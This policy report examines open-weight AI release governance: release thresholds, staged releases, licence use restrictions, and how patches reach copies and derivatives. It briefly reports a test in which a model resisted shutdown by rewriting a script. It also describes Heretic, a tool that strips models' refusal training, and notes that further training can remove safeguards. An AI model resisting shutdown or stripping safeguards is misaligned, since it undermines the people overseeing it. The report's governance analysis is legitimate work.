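The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website on December 4, so 观察者网 had to use copies that readers had saved. Press coverage up to December 5 contained no explanation and no sign that the document had returned, and ChinaTechNews described the rules that day without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek had presented the policy as an internal framework, so its staff may still be applying it. The next model card may give a first indication of whether they are, because under the policy it should include the statement about evaluation.

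### Two extra weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back its weights for safety reasons. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards before letting anyone download the model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that Z.ai launched OpenVuln at the same time, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. Some defenders could therefore use GLM-5.3 before attackers could download it. Z.ai let an announced date pass and published the weights on August 28.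 IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that this followed two additional weeks of safety evaluation.

Times Now's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The article also lists three protections Z.ai had added. Only one of them, training the model to refuse malicious tasks, is part of the weights. The other two are systems that screen risky requests and monitoring of the model's work.

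Z.ai's own test results show how hard such a model is to classify. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits flaws, it scored 54.4, up from the previous version's 24.4, but KIberblick notes that it remained behind both rivals. If DeepSeek's rules had applied, with those two rivals as the reference, the first test would have pointed to L3 and the second to a lower level. Whoever selects the tests therefore has some influence over the level.

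A sponsor can also publish a deliberately weakened model. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer.

### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI recommended this kind of staging to developers generally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers place each model in one of three zones.

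The developer publishes the weights in full if the model is in the green zone, meaning its risk is acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards or retrains it for harm. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. The developer might release the model gradually, limit access to vetted researchers, or offer an API while it continues to evaluate the weights. If a model crosses a red line, it is in the red zone and the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers this only after publishing the weights, the rest of the ecosystem has to respond.

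Tse and colleagues set their traffic-light zones more strictly for open weights than for hosted models. A company that hosts its own model can assess it with the filters and monitoring it plans to use, while a company that publishes weights should assess the most dangerous thing a skilled and well-funded group could make from them. A modest capability can therefore be acceptable behind an API but too dangerous to publish. The zones also depend on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model's zone could change as defences improve or fall behind.

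To find the worst case, developers have to retrain a copy of their own model for misuse, edit its weights directly, and measure what it can then do. Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on the model's dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who has the weights can also modify the model. Tse and colleagues therefore call for audits with full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Concordia AI's own evaluation of DeepSeek's model did not meet that standard, because its testers worked through an API.

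DeepSeek tests for loss of control before publishing weights, but Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's shutdown results are at least some evidence for DeepSeek's position, because people who download the model don't get the filters that reduced the rate from 40% to 12%, though rewriting a script in a test is still far from escaping human control.

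### OpenAI's fixed thresholds

OpenAI, which mostly keeps its models closed, has applied a different kind of rule when publishing weights. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability in absolute terms. For example, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

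Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse, the kind of worst-case test that Tse and colleagues recommend. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to release the weights. OpenAI may have revised the thresholds since. 刘 reports that in November 2026 the company published an account of its risk controls from training to deployment and said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

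DeepSeek's levels change with the competition, while OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology is fixed. Both companies can ask outsiders for advice, but their own people decide whether to release the weights.

### The case for leaving it to the sponsor

The best argument for letting the sponsor decide alone is that it knows the model better than anyone else does and bears the consequences if a release goes badly. Outside review, the argument goes, takes too long in a field where a model may be out of date within months, and adding another decision-maker would delay the decision without improving it.

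The sponsor's knowledge of the model is a good reason to include it in the release decision, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else. Nobody knows more about how the model was made. The sponsor has the training data, the code, unpublished test results and the equipment to retrain the model for a worst-case test. But the danger of a release depends largely on what others will do with the weights, and the sponsor has less of an advantage in predicting that. Outside security specialists may know more about how attackers work, and the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's own model developed faster than the company expected, according to its model card. A sponsor can also share what it knows by giving reviewers full access.

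The second premise is only partly true. A sponsor whose model contributes to a disaster could lose customers and its reputation, and perhaps face lawsuits. But most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the release, while the sponsor gains users and prestige from it. The sponsor may also escape blame, because Tse and colleagues note that developers cannot trace misuse of downloaded weights to its source. A company that receives most of the benefit and suffers only part of the harm will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

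Commercial pressure to release is also greatest for the models under DeepSeek's strictest rules. A model reaches L3 by matching the best closed models, so the release that most needs a documented safety margin would bring the company the most attention. 刘 therefore doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when safety and business conflict. But a company that sells access to a hosted model earns more if customers cannot download it, so it could also cite safety to withhold harmless weights. Outsiders who cannot see the analysis cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or commercial reasons.

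The third premise has more support. Concordia AI published its results on V4 Pro 0813 on November 25, over three months after the date in the model's name. Anyone could already download the model by then, so the review could inform users but not stop the release. Waiting for a review before release also has drawbacks, since defenders go without the model and less careful competitors may publish first.

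Reviewers don't have to take that long, though. Vetted partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights, which it did two weeks after the announcement. Outside reviewers can test a model at the same time as the sponsor if the sponsor gives them access early enough. The need for speed is therefore a reason to give reviewers a deadline rather than to exclude them.

Reviewers may also need oversight. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines, tested DeepSeek's model for a fee, and co-wrote a second framework with Z.ai that presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example to follow. The fee did not depend on the results, which were unflattering. Still, one organisation is helping to set the standards, checking a company against them and advising its competitor. Reviewers can report what they find but cannot make the companies that hire them delay a release.

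### Why acceptable releases can add up

A sponsor could judge its own model perfectly and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have approved. This can happen because the danger of a release is usually measured by its marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If H(S) is the expected harm when a set of tools S is available, the marginal risk of releasing a model m is H(S + m) − H(S). A model that only repeats what is already cheap and easy to obtain has almost no marginal risk, however alarming its abilities look in isolation.

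This is a sensible test, and without it sponsors would withhold many harmless models, but it depends on choosing the right comparison. A closed model with the same abilities is not an equal substitute, because its provider can refuse requests and close accounts. The comparison should also account for hardware costs. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB and calls the hardware requirement brutal, so relatively few people can use it at home. A smaller model with identical scores would reach many more people, so its marginal risk would be higher. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

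Total expected harm can grow because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every sponsor refuses to publish a model that would raise expected harm by more than 5%. Ten releases at that limit would raise it by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and twenty would raise it to more than two and a half times its original level, even though every sponsor had followed the rule. Real increases will be less regular, and defenders can use the same models to reduce harm, but the rule doesn't limit the total.

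DeepSeek's levels can drift in the same way. When a rival publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that was L2 can become L1 without having changed, and it then no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The red lines don't change when rivals improve, but DeepSeek applies them only from L2 upwards. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this drift in biology, but it sometimes means holding back a model when others have already published an equivalent one.

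DeepSeek partly addressed the problem. 程 reports that DeepSeek's assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Tse and colleagues similarly ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated releases should change the threshold. A company could learn from such records that the total risk is becoming too high, but it can withhold only its own models. If it holds one back and a competitor publishes an equivalent the following month, it loses users and prevents very little. A limit on the total risk would have to bind several sponsors at once, which no company's internal committee can arrange.

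## Restricting use through the licence

A sponsor usually restricts the use of a published model through its licence, which gives recipients permission to copy, run and change the weights. A use restriction denies this permission for certain purposes or conduct, such as building weapons or disabling a safety filter. Many sponsors list the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable-use policy. A duty to credit the sponsor or pass on a copy of the licence is not a use restriction, because it does not limit what anyone does with the model.

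How well a restriction works depends on what it forbids, who can detect a breach, what remedy follows, and whether it binds derivatives (models that others make from the original). A weakness in any one of these can leave the restriction with little effect. For example, a sponsor cannot act on a breach it never learns about, and people can easily avoid a ban that lapses when someone retrains the model.

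Most popular models have no such terms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of the 500, 425 stated a licence but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy. About 61% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the recipient keeps certain notices. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. The count excludes Alibaba's published usage policy for them because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

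### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 24, 2025 had an unusually direct safety restriction, which automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a guardrail without "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The term "Guardrail" covered safety guardrails and their settings, along with encryption, authentication and other technical limits in the model. A hospital could replace a general filter on medical advice with one suited to doctors, but it could not switch the filter off without replacing it. NVIDIA did not define "substantially similar" or say who would judge whether a replacement qualified.

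The licence also required users to follow NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms, a separate document. NVIDIA could label a model "Special-Purpose", meaning that it was competent only at a narrow set of tasks and should not be used for others. It could also update the licence at any time, but only to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. Users then had to accept the new terms or stop using the model and its derivatives. If a government had banned some use of AI, for example, NVIDIA could have added the ban to the terms for copies people had already downloaded.

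NVIDIA had little chance of detecting a breach, such as a company removing a filter on its own servers, because the licence did not require users to report changes to guardrails or to let NVIDIA inspect their systems. A breach ended the user's rights without any notice from NVIDIA, but the model would continue to run, and NVIDIA would have had to go to court to stop a user who ignored the termination.

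The licence was also ambiguous about derivatives. It treated anyone who used a derivative as having accepted its terms. But distributors had to include a copy of the licence only with the original model, and they could offer derivatives on different terms if their own use of the original complied with the licence. Someone could therefore download a retrained NVIDIA model in good faith without seeing the guardrail clause.

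### What NVIDIA gave up in 2026

NVIDIA (2026) dropped all four powers in its Open Model Agreement of April 2, 2026, and made the user's rights irrevocable. Under the agreement, those rights end only if the user files a lawsuit alleging that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. Users must still pass on the licence and notices, obey export laws and indemnify NVIDIA against certain claims.

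NVIDIA soon moved to a still simpler licence. On May 28 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in its Cosmos (simulation), Isaac GR00T (robotics), Ising (quantum computing) and Nemotron (AI agents) families. By August 13 NVIDIA had applied it to 19 models, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the foundation's request for the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence. NVIDIA had also announced the licence for its latest Alpamayo driving models.

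OpenMDW-1.1 lets recipients "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". If they distribute any of the materials, they must keep the licence text and the notices of copyright and origin. They lose their rights if they sue over patent or copyright infringement, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them.

| Term | NVIDIA licence, October 2025 | NVIDIA agreement, April 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
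|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a guardrail without a similar replacement | Ends the user's rights | No term | No term |
| Trustworthy AI terms | User must follow them | No term | No term |
| Changing the terms for existing copies | Allowed for legal or regulatory reasons | No term; rights are irrevocable | No term |
| "Special-Purpose" label | NVIDIA may apply it | No term | No term |
| Export laws | User must obey them | User must obey them | No term, though the laws still apply |
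| Suing over infringement | Ends the user's rights | Ends the user's rights | Ends the user's rights, except in response to a suit |

So NVIDIA gave up its safety powers in April, before it adopted OpenMDW. Adopting OpenMDW removed the export term, which can matter for safety because export laws restrict some destinations, users and uses. But a company subject to those laws has to obey them whatever the licence says.

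The older texts are still in use. NVIDIA's *License* page for one research project places the weights under the Open Model License and requires distributors to comply with the Trustworthy AI terms. NVIDIA also applies the April agreement to a version of Meta's Muse Glimmer that it offers through its own service, even though the base model has an Apache licence. Deployers therefore have to check the terms of each model they use, because they cannot reliably infer them from the sponsor's name.

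### Google's right to restrict Gemma "remotely or otherwise"

Google went further than NVIDIA in its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the models released before Gemma 4. The terms forbid illegal uses and any use on a separate list. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms.

That right gives Google formal authority over downloaded weights but almost no practical control, because Google cannot disable them. The clause could matter more for hosted services, because the terms also cover access through an API or website. For example, Google could block a customer on its own cloud or demand that another provider block one.

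Google can terminate the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. This remedy is clearer than NVIDIA's, but Google would still have to discover the breach and would usually have to trust the user to delete the files.

The Gemma terms are strictest on derivatives. Anyone who distributes one must write Google's use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipients, tell them about the restrictions, and give them a copy of Google's terms. Derivatives include models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it. A company could therefore fall under the terms even if its product contains none of Gemma's weights, although an outsider would find it hard to prove where its training text came from.

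On April 2, 2026, the same day as NVIDIA's agreement, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) describes the models as the first Gemma models under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. For this generation, Google gave up the list of prohibited uses, the right to restrict use, the power to order deletion after misuse, and the requirement that redistributors pass restrictions on. Apache 2.0 requires redistributors to keep notices and state what they have changed, which helps people trace a derivative but does not limit its use.

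The change did not apply to the older models. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, nearly all of them presumably from the generations that Google's own terms cover.

### Meta's Llama terms and the Muse models

Meta's licence for Llama includes its acceptable-use policy, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A user who breaks the policy therefore breaks the licence. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that Meta can then terminate the user's rights without allowing time to correct the breach, and that the user must delete the model.

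The Llama 4 policy, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, covers obvious crimes but also requires users to tell the people who use their systems about any known dangers. Meta also withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though people there may still use products that contain these models. Meta asks the public to report violations, so detection depends largely on outsiders.

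Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also applies the licence and the use policy to fine-tuned versions of Llama. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires developers who distribute a model improved with Llama or its output to begin the model's name with "Llama". Although this is a branding rule, it makes derivatives easier to find on a host when developers comply.

Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, beside its newer Muse family, but its recent open-weight models have different licence terms. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters (individual weights), from Muse and released it under Apache 2.0 on August 10, 2026.

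Meta then released a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, on more restrictive terms. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, October 15, 2026) announces a new "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. The announcement mentions no restrictions for safety. It cites extra safety training and an evaluation against Meta's own release thresholds as protection against misuse.

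### Whether restrictions survive downstream

Even a restriction that legally binds derivative models has little effect if the people who receive those models don't know about it. Several research teams have therefore traced what happens to licence labels as models pass from one developer to the next.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) looks most directly at derivatives uploaded to a host. It covers about two million models on Hugging Face and compares each derivative's licence with that of its parent. Licence changes tended to run from commercial licences towards permissive and copyleft ones. (Copyleft licences require derivatives to remain open on the same terms.) A single ordering of the licences accounted for 84% of the changes. Among Creative Commons licences, a family of standard public licences, bans on commercial use tended to appear in parent models' licences but not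 in those of their descendants.

The study uses Gemma to illustrate the effect of such a change. Google's terms prohibit pornographic uses and require distributors to pass the terms on. A developer who relabels a Gemma derivative with an ordinary permissive licence leaves the next user unaware of the ban, which may still apply in law. The 84% figure describes the direction of licence changes, not the share of derivatives that lose a restriction.

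Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often restrictions disappear at a later step, from model to application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, they searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to confirm that each program ran the model rather than just mentioning it, which left about 136,000 software projects. They then compared each model's licence with the project's.

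Licences written for AI, which often restrict use, survived in only 0.4% of these steps. Bans on commercial use survived in 6.7%. Overall, 35.5% of the steps replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a later audit, found a 4.2% survival rate for AI-specific licences. The tenfold difference suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers count, though both rates are very low.

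Jewitt and colleagues' two rates are good evidence that applications rarely display the restrictions, but they do not measure misuse and are weaker evidence that developers have broken the restrictions. An application's licence normally covers the programmer's own code, and many programs download the model separately from its original page. A programmer can therefore put an MIT licence, a short permissive one, on that code without claiming to relicense the model. However, as they note, AI licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even when its own code has a different licence.

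### Meta's notice to Heretic

Public cases of enforcement are hard to find. One concerns Heretic, an open source project whose software removes a language model's trained tendency to refuse requests. Meta sent the project a legal notice about modified versions of Llama through a services provider, which Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes as Meta's representative. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled.

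The case shows that a licence can have an effect without a lawsuit. Heretic was easy to find because it published its models openly, and it complied when it received the notice. But it could not control copies that others had already downloaded, and anyone with the software and a Llama model could make a new one. AI-Radar interprets the notice as part of a wider effort by technology companies to protect their intellectual property, so the case is not clear evidence that a company enforced a licence for safety reasons.

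### The case against relying on licences

Critics argue that use restrictions will hardly deter the people most likely to cause serious harm. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon is already willing to commit grave crimes, and can get the weights from an unofficial copy without agreeing to the licence.

Breaches are also hard to detect. Chae and colleagues observe that open-weight developers, unlike providers of closed models, often cannot monitor downstream use. NVIDIA, for example, would usually have learned of a breach of its guardrail clause only if the user published the modified model or someone revealed what the user had done.

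The legal basis for these licences is also uncertain. A licence gets much of its force from copyright, because copying a protected work without permission is infringement. Chae and colleagues explain that copyright requires human authorship, which an automated training process may not supply. Courts have not settled whether model weights qualify for copyright. If they do not, a sponsor loses its simplest claim against a stranger who copies them, and may have to show that the stranger agreed to a contract.

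Rules on a separate web page can be difficult to enforce. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew of them or had clear notice. A sponsor can strengthen its case by making people accept the terms before they download the model, but a person who gets it from someone else's page may never be asked to accept them.

A use policy can conflict with the licence it accompanies. Apache 2.0 gives broad rights to use and modify a work, and Chae and colleagues argue that it does not allow an added list of forbidden uses. Alibaba's policy for Qwen has this weakness. The conflict is built into open source licensing because the Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that discriminate against fields of use. A ban on surveillance or weapons work would violate this requirement, which Dolan affirmed that OpenMDW-1.1 meets.

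### Why restrictions can still matter

A licence can be useful even if it does not stop everyone. Large companies are easy to identify and can lose a lot in a lawsuit. ConductAtlas advises legal teams to record every copy of Llama 3 they run so that they can delete the copies quickly if Meta terminates the licence. ConductAtlas sells compliance monitoring, but its advice describes a practical consequence that a permissive licence does not have.

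Businesses can also cause harm without intending to. A firm might remove a guardrail because it slows a product or annoys customers. NVIDIA's clause gave that firm's lawyers a reason to ask what would replace the guardrail. They might have asked even though NVIDIA was unlikely to discover the change, because employees could disclose it or a later lawsuit could expose the firm's records.

Hosts can also help enforce restrictions. Chae and colleagues propose that hosts make users acknowledge safety information before downloading, let people report violations, and remove or restrict models with a record of misuse. A sponsor with a restrictive licence can tell a host that a derivative breaks the licence. If the model is under Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW-1.1, removing its guardrails doesn't break the licence, so the host has to rely on its own rules or the law.

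Some licences try to carry their restrictions over to each new version. OpenRAIL-M, a general licence adapted from one for the language model BLOOM, lets developers choose different terms for a derivative but requires them to include at least the original use restrictions, according to its text in ScanCode LicenseDB. Chae and colleagues suggest adding an acceptable-use policy to a modified version of Apache 2.0, which would remove the conflict between the two documents. Neither approach solves the problem of detection. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that sponsors who need compliance add separate contracts or control who can download the model.

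The evidence suggests that use restrictions can influence identifiable firms and give hosts grounds to act, but are a poor defence against determined attackers. NVIDIA and Google therefore lost a modest amount of power over ordinary businesses, and very little over criminals, when they gave up these restrictions.

### Why sponsors gave up these powers

The companies' stated reasons are mostly about convenience. Google wrote that developers needed "autonomy, control, and clarity", and that Apache 2.0 would spare them having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Kari Briski, NVIDIA's vice president of generative AI, called OpenMDW "a simpler, more consistent standard". The foundation named restrictive usage limits as one of the problems the licence addressed. Neither company explained in its statement why it no longer needed the safety clauses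 it was dropping.

Dolan gives a more technical explanation for OpenMDW. A model release can combine weights, software, documentation and data, and different kinds of intellectual property rights apply to them. Academic researchers had found it complicated to choose a licence for each part and wanted one that covered the whole release. This is a good reason for a single licence, but it does not explain why OpenMDW has no safety terms, since a single licence could include them.

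Competition is a likely reason, although the sponsors did not give it. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) summarises an article that presents Muse Glimmer's Apache licence as part of an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". A company choosing between two similar models may well prefer one that its lawyers can approve without studying a custom agreement.

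Weak enforcement probably made the decision easier. The firms most likely to obey a use restriction are also the ones that spend money checking it, so most of the cost falls on the sponsor's best-behaved users. To enforce the restriction, the sponsor might have to sue companies it hopes will adopt its products. NVIDIA has a further incentive to encourage wide use because it sells the chips that many of these models run on.

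Meta's recent choices fit this commercial explanation. It dropped Llama's restrictions for a small model that competes for developers' attention, but kept commercial terms for its most capable open-weight model. Meta would have had little reason to write a new licence for Muse Spark Open if it thought licences were useless. It probably expects the large businesses covered by the commercial terms to be too visible to avoid paying.

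## Patching a model that others have copied

A licence can limit how people use a model, but correcting a fault requires a patch, which is a changed version meant to replace a faulty or dangerous one. A patch protects people only after someone has made and published it and whoever runs the model has installed it. The sponsor of an open-weight model can make and publish a patch whenever it likes, but can install it only on its own servers.

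A patch may change a model's weights or something around them, such as a filter or system prompt. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose an unusually small patch for the months between major releases. It consists of 50 "virtual tokens", learned strings of numbers that go in front of every input, and adds only 0.003% to the size of Meta's Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained these numbers to make a faulty model answer more like a safer one. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, patching a model helped about as much as replacing it with a safer one. However, customers would have to add the patch themselves and could leave it out.

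### How a fix reaches users

| Item with the fault | What its maker does | What others still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Replaces the model on its servers | Nothing |
| Software library | Publishes a new version | Each project that uses the library adopts the new version |
| Open-weight model | Uploads new weights | Each deployer downloads them, tests them and replaces the old file |
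| Derivative of an open-weight model | Uploads new base weights | The modifier rebuilds the derivative, then each deployer replaces its copy |

When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, ChatGPT users got the earlier model back without doing anything. Tse and colleagues contrast this kind of universal fix with updates to open weights, which work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them.

Ordinary software libraries have the same weakness, but their makers and users have had decades to build tools to deal with it. Libraries have version numbers, public databases list their known vulnerabilities, and programs such as Dependabot can propose updates automatically. Even so, fixes spread slowly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, the main collection of Java libraries.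 Projects that had set Dependabot to propose new versions adopted a fixed release after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Only 8.5% of the adoptions came from projects with that setting on. An earlier study, *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), found a median delay of 151 days when a fix was already available.

Many of the projects that updated were probably not reacting to the danger. Most projects got the fix through routine maintenance, and only 7% of the update discussions that Hasan and colleagues sampled mentioned the vulnerability. The medians also leave out projects that never updated. Of 44,450 cases in which a project was exposed to a vulnerability, the researchers could identify the change that adopted the fix in only 1,677.

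### How often people replace a model

Routine maintenance changes a project's models much less often than its software libraries. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of GitHub projects that use open models. The projects changed their models in 14.4% of these comparisons and their libraries in 38.1%. Nearly 89% of the model changes were additions, so projects usually kept the old model when they brought in a new one.

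A fixed library normally arrives as a new version under the same name, and the researchers counted 5,608 such updates. A fixed model often has a new name, so a project has to replace one model with another. The researchers found only 44 replacements, in 23 of 451 release histories. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the model changes, citing poor or inconsistent output in only four.

These figures come from well-maintained projects with regular releases, so neglected ones may do worse. But the study could also have missed some fixes, because it tracked models by name. If a sponsor uploaded corrected weights under the old name, a program that downloaded the model again could receive the fix without any change to its code.

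A sponsor may also have to upload the fix in several places. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes some models whose developers updated the GitHub and Hugging Face pages at different times, and others whose developers did not synchronise the pages at all. A deployer who watches only one page could miss a correction on the other.

The best measurements from working servers concern Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses where outsiders could reach an Ollama server. For five security flaws, they checked how many servers running a version older than the fix had upgraded by the end of the year. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% had done so at the same address.

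Overall figures looked much better, with the share of servers exposed to one flaw falling from 55% to 24% in the seven months after the fix. Most of that fall came from old servers disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software. A sponsor that looked only at the share of users on a fixed version could therefore wrongly conclude that existing users were installing the fix.

The Ollama study measured the program that runs the models, so it is indirect evidence about weights. The servers it covered were also open to the whole internet, which suggests many of their owners were careless. The study would have counted owners as having disappeared if they upgraded a server and then moved it or put it behind a firewall. Still, the upgrade rates are so low that a sponsor would be unwise to assume people who run their own models will install a fix.

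There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly derivatives adopt a corrected base model. Download statistics are also limited. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) had to rely on its own daily record of downloads, because Hugging Face then gave only a running total for each model. Even a full download history would not show whether people had stopped using the old file.

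### Why a derivative keeps the old fault

A derivative is a separate file, so correcting the base model does not change it. Suppose the base model has weights B, and a modifier's further training changes them by F. The derivative's weights are then B + F, and they remain B + F after the sponsor publishes corrected weights B′.

The modifier can try to reuse their changes by adding F to the corrected base, which gives B′ + F. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tests this idea. After some further training, models that started from recycled changes did better on a set of school mathematics problems than models given only the ordinary training. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to transfer the changes without retraining or extra data.

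These methods could make updates much easier, but the modifier still has to carry them out. The safety fix also may not survive, because some of the changes the modifier made to the old base when training F may work against it. The modifier therefore has to test the combined model again. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* warns that easier updates must not compromise a model's integrity.

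Other derivatives need different work. Updating a compressed copy means compressing the corrected weights again. A merged model combines several models, and a fault from one of them may be hard to separate from the rest. A distilled model may share no weights with the original, so its maker would have to train it again on the corrected model's answers.

Patching the models derived from one release can take a lot of work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* shows a family tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 with 146 derivatives, not counting private or unlabelled ones.

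*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how derivatives respond to a known fault. It covers 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe, often because the file could run hidden code when a program opened it. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had 24 derivatives, of which only four had moved to a safer file format. This should be among the easiest faults to fix, since a developer can save the same weights in another format without changing the model's behaviour. A fix that changes behaviour would need more testing and give the developers of derivatives more reasons to delay.

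### Faults that users want fixed and abilities that some want to keep

Not every user of a dangerous model wants it patched, though people often discuss patching as if all of them did. A hospital whose model gives wrong drug doses does want the repair, just as a car owner wants faulty brakes fixed. The hospital may be slow to install a patch because it doesn't know about it or lacks the staff to test it, but better notices and simpler updates would help.

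A patch that removes a dangerous capability is different because the people who misuse that capability don't want the patch. If a model can help people attack computer networks, those who use it that way have every reason to keep the old version, which still works. They may even learn from the sponsor's announcement which version to look for. Making the update simpler would not persuade them to install it.

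An invented example shows how far the two cases can diverge. Suppose a model has 1,000 deployments and the sponsor publishes a patch.

| Type of deployment | Number | Share that adopts the patch | Patched | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the sponsor's own service | 300 | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| Self-hosted | 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Derivatives | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64% | 640 | 360 |

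If the fault is accidental and every deployment is equally likely to cause harm, the patch prevents 64% of the future harm. Derivatives make up a fifth of the deployments but almost half of the unpatched ones, so the sponsor would probably do the most good by contacting the modifiers with the most users.

Now suppose the patch removes a dangerous capability, and ten of the self-hosted deployments belong to people who use it to plan attacks. All ten will be among the 200 that do not update. If the sponsor persuaded another 150 self-hosted deployers to install the patch, the average would rise from 64% to 79%, but the same ten would still have the capability. Even full adoption on the sponsor's service gives limited protection, because an attacker who loses access there can download the old weights from someone else. For misuse, only adoption among people who intend harm matters, and that will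 be close to zero however high the average is.

Some cases fall between these two. A patch that makes a model refuse more questions about software flaws may also hinder the people who repair them, so honest users may keep the old version too. A patch that removes a capability still protects new users who download the latest version, and it may stop a person who would misuse the model on impulse but would not search for an old copy.

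### How long safeguards last

Even after a patch is installed, people who hold a model's weights can remove safeguards that its developer added after the main training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal harder. Some developers have designed safeguards to resist removal and reported encouraging results, but outside testers have generally defeated them with far less effort than those results suggested.

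A large model's size offers some protection, since few people have the equipment and expertise to retrain it. But one capable group can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report more uncertainty about the remaining risk of an open-weight model than they would for the same model behind an API.

### Filtering the training data

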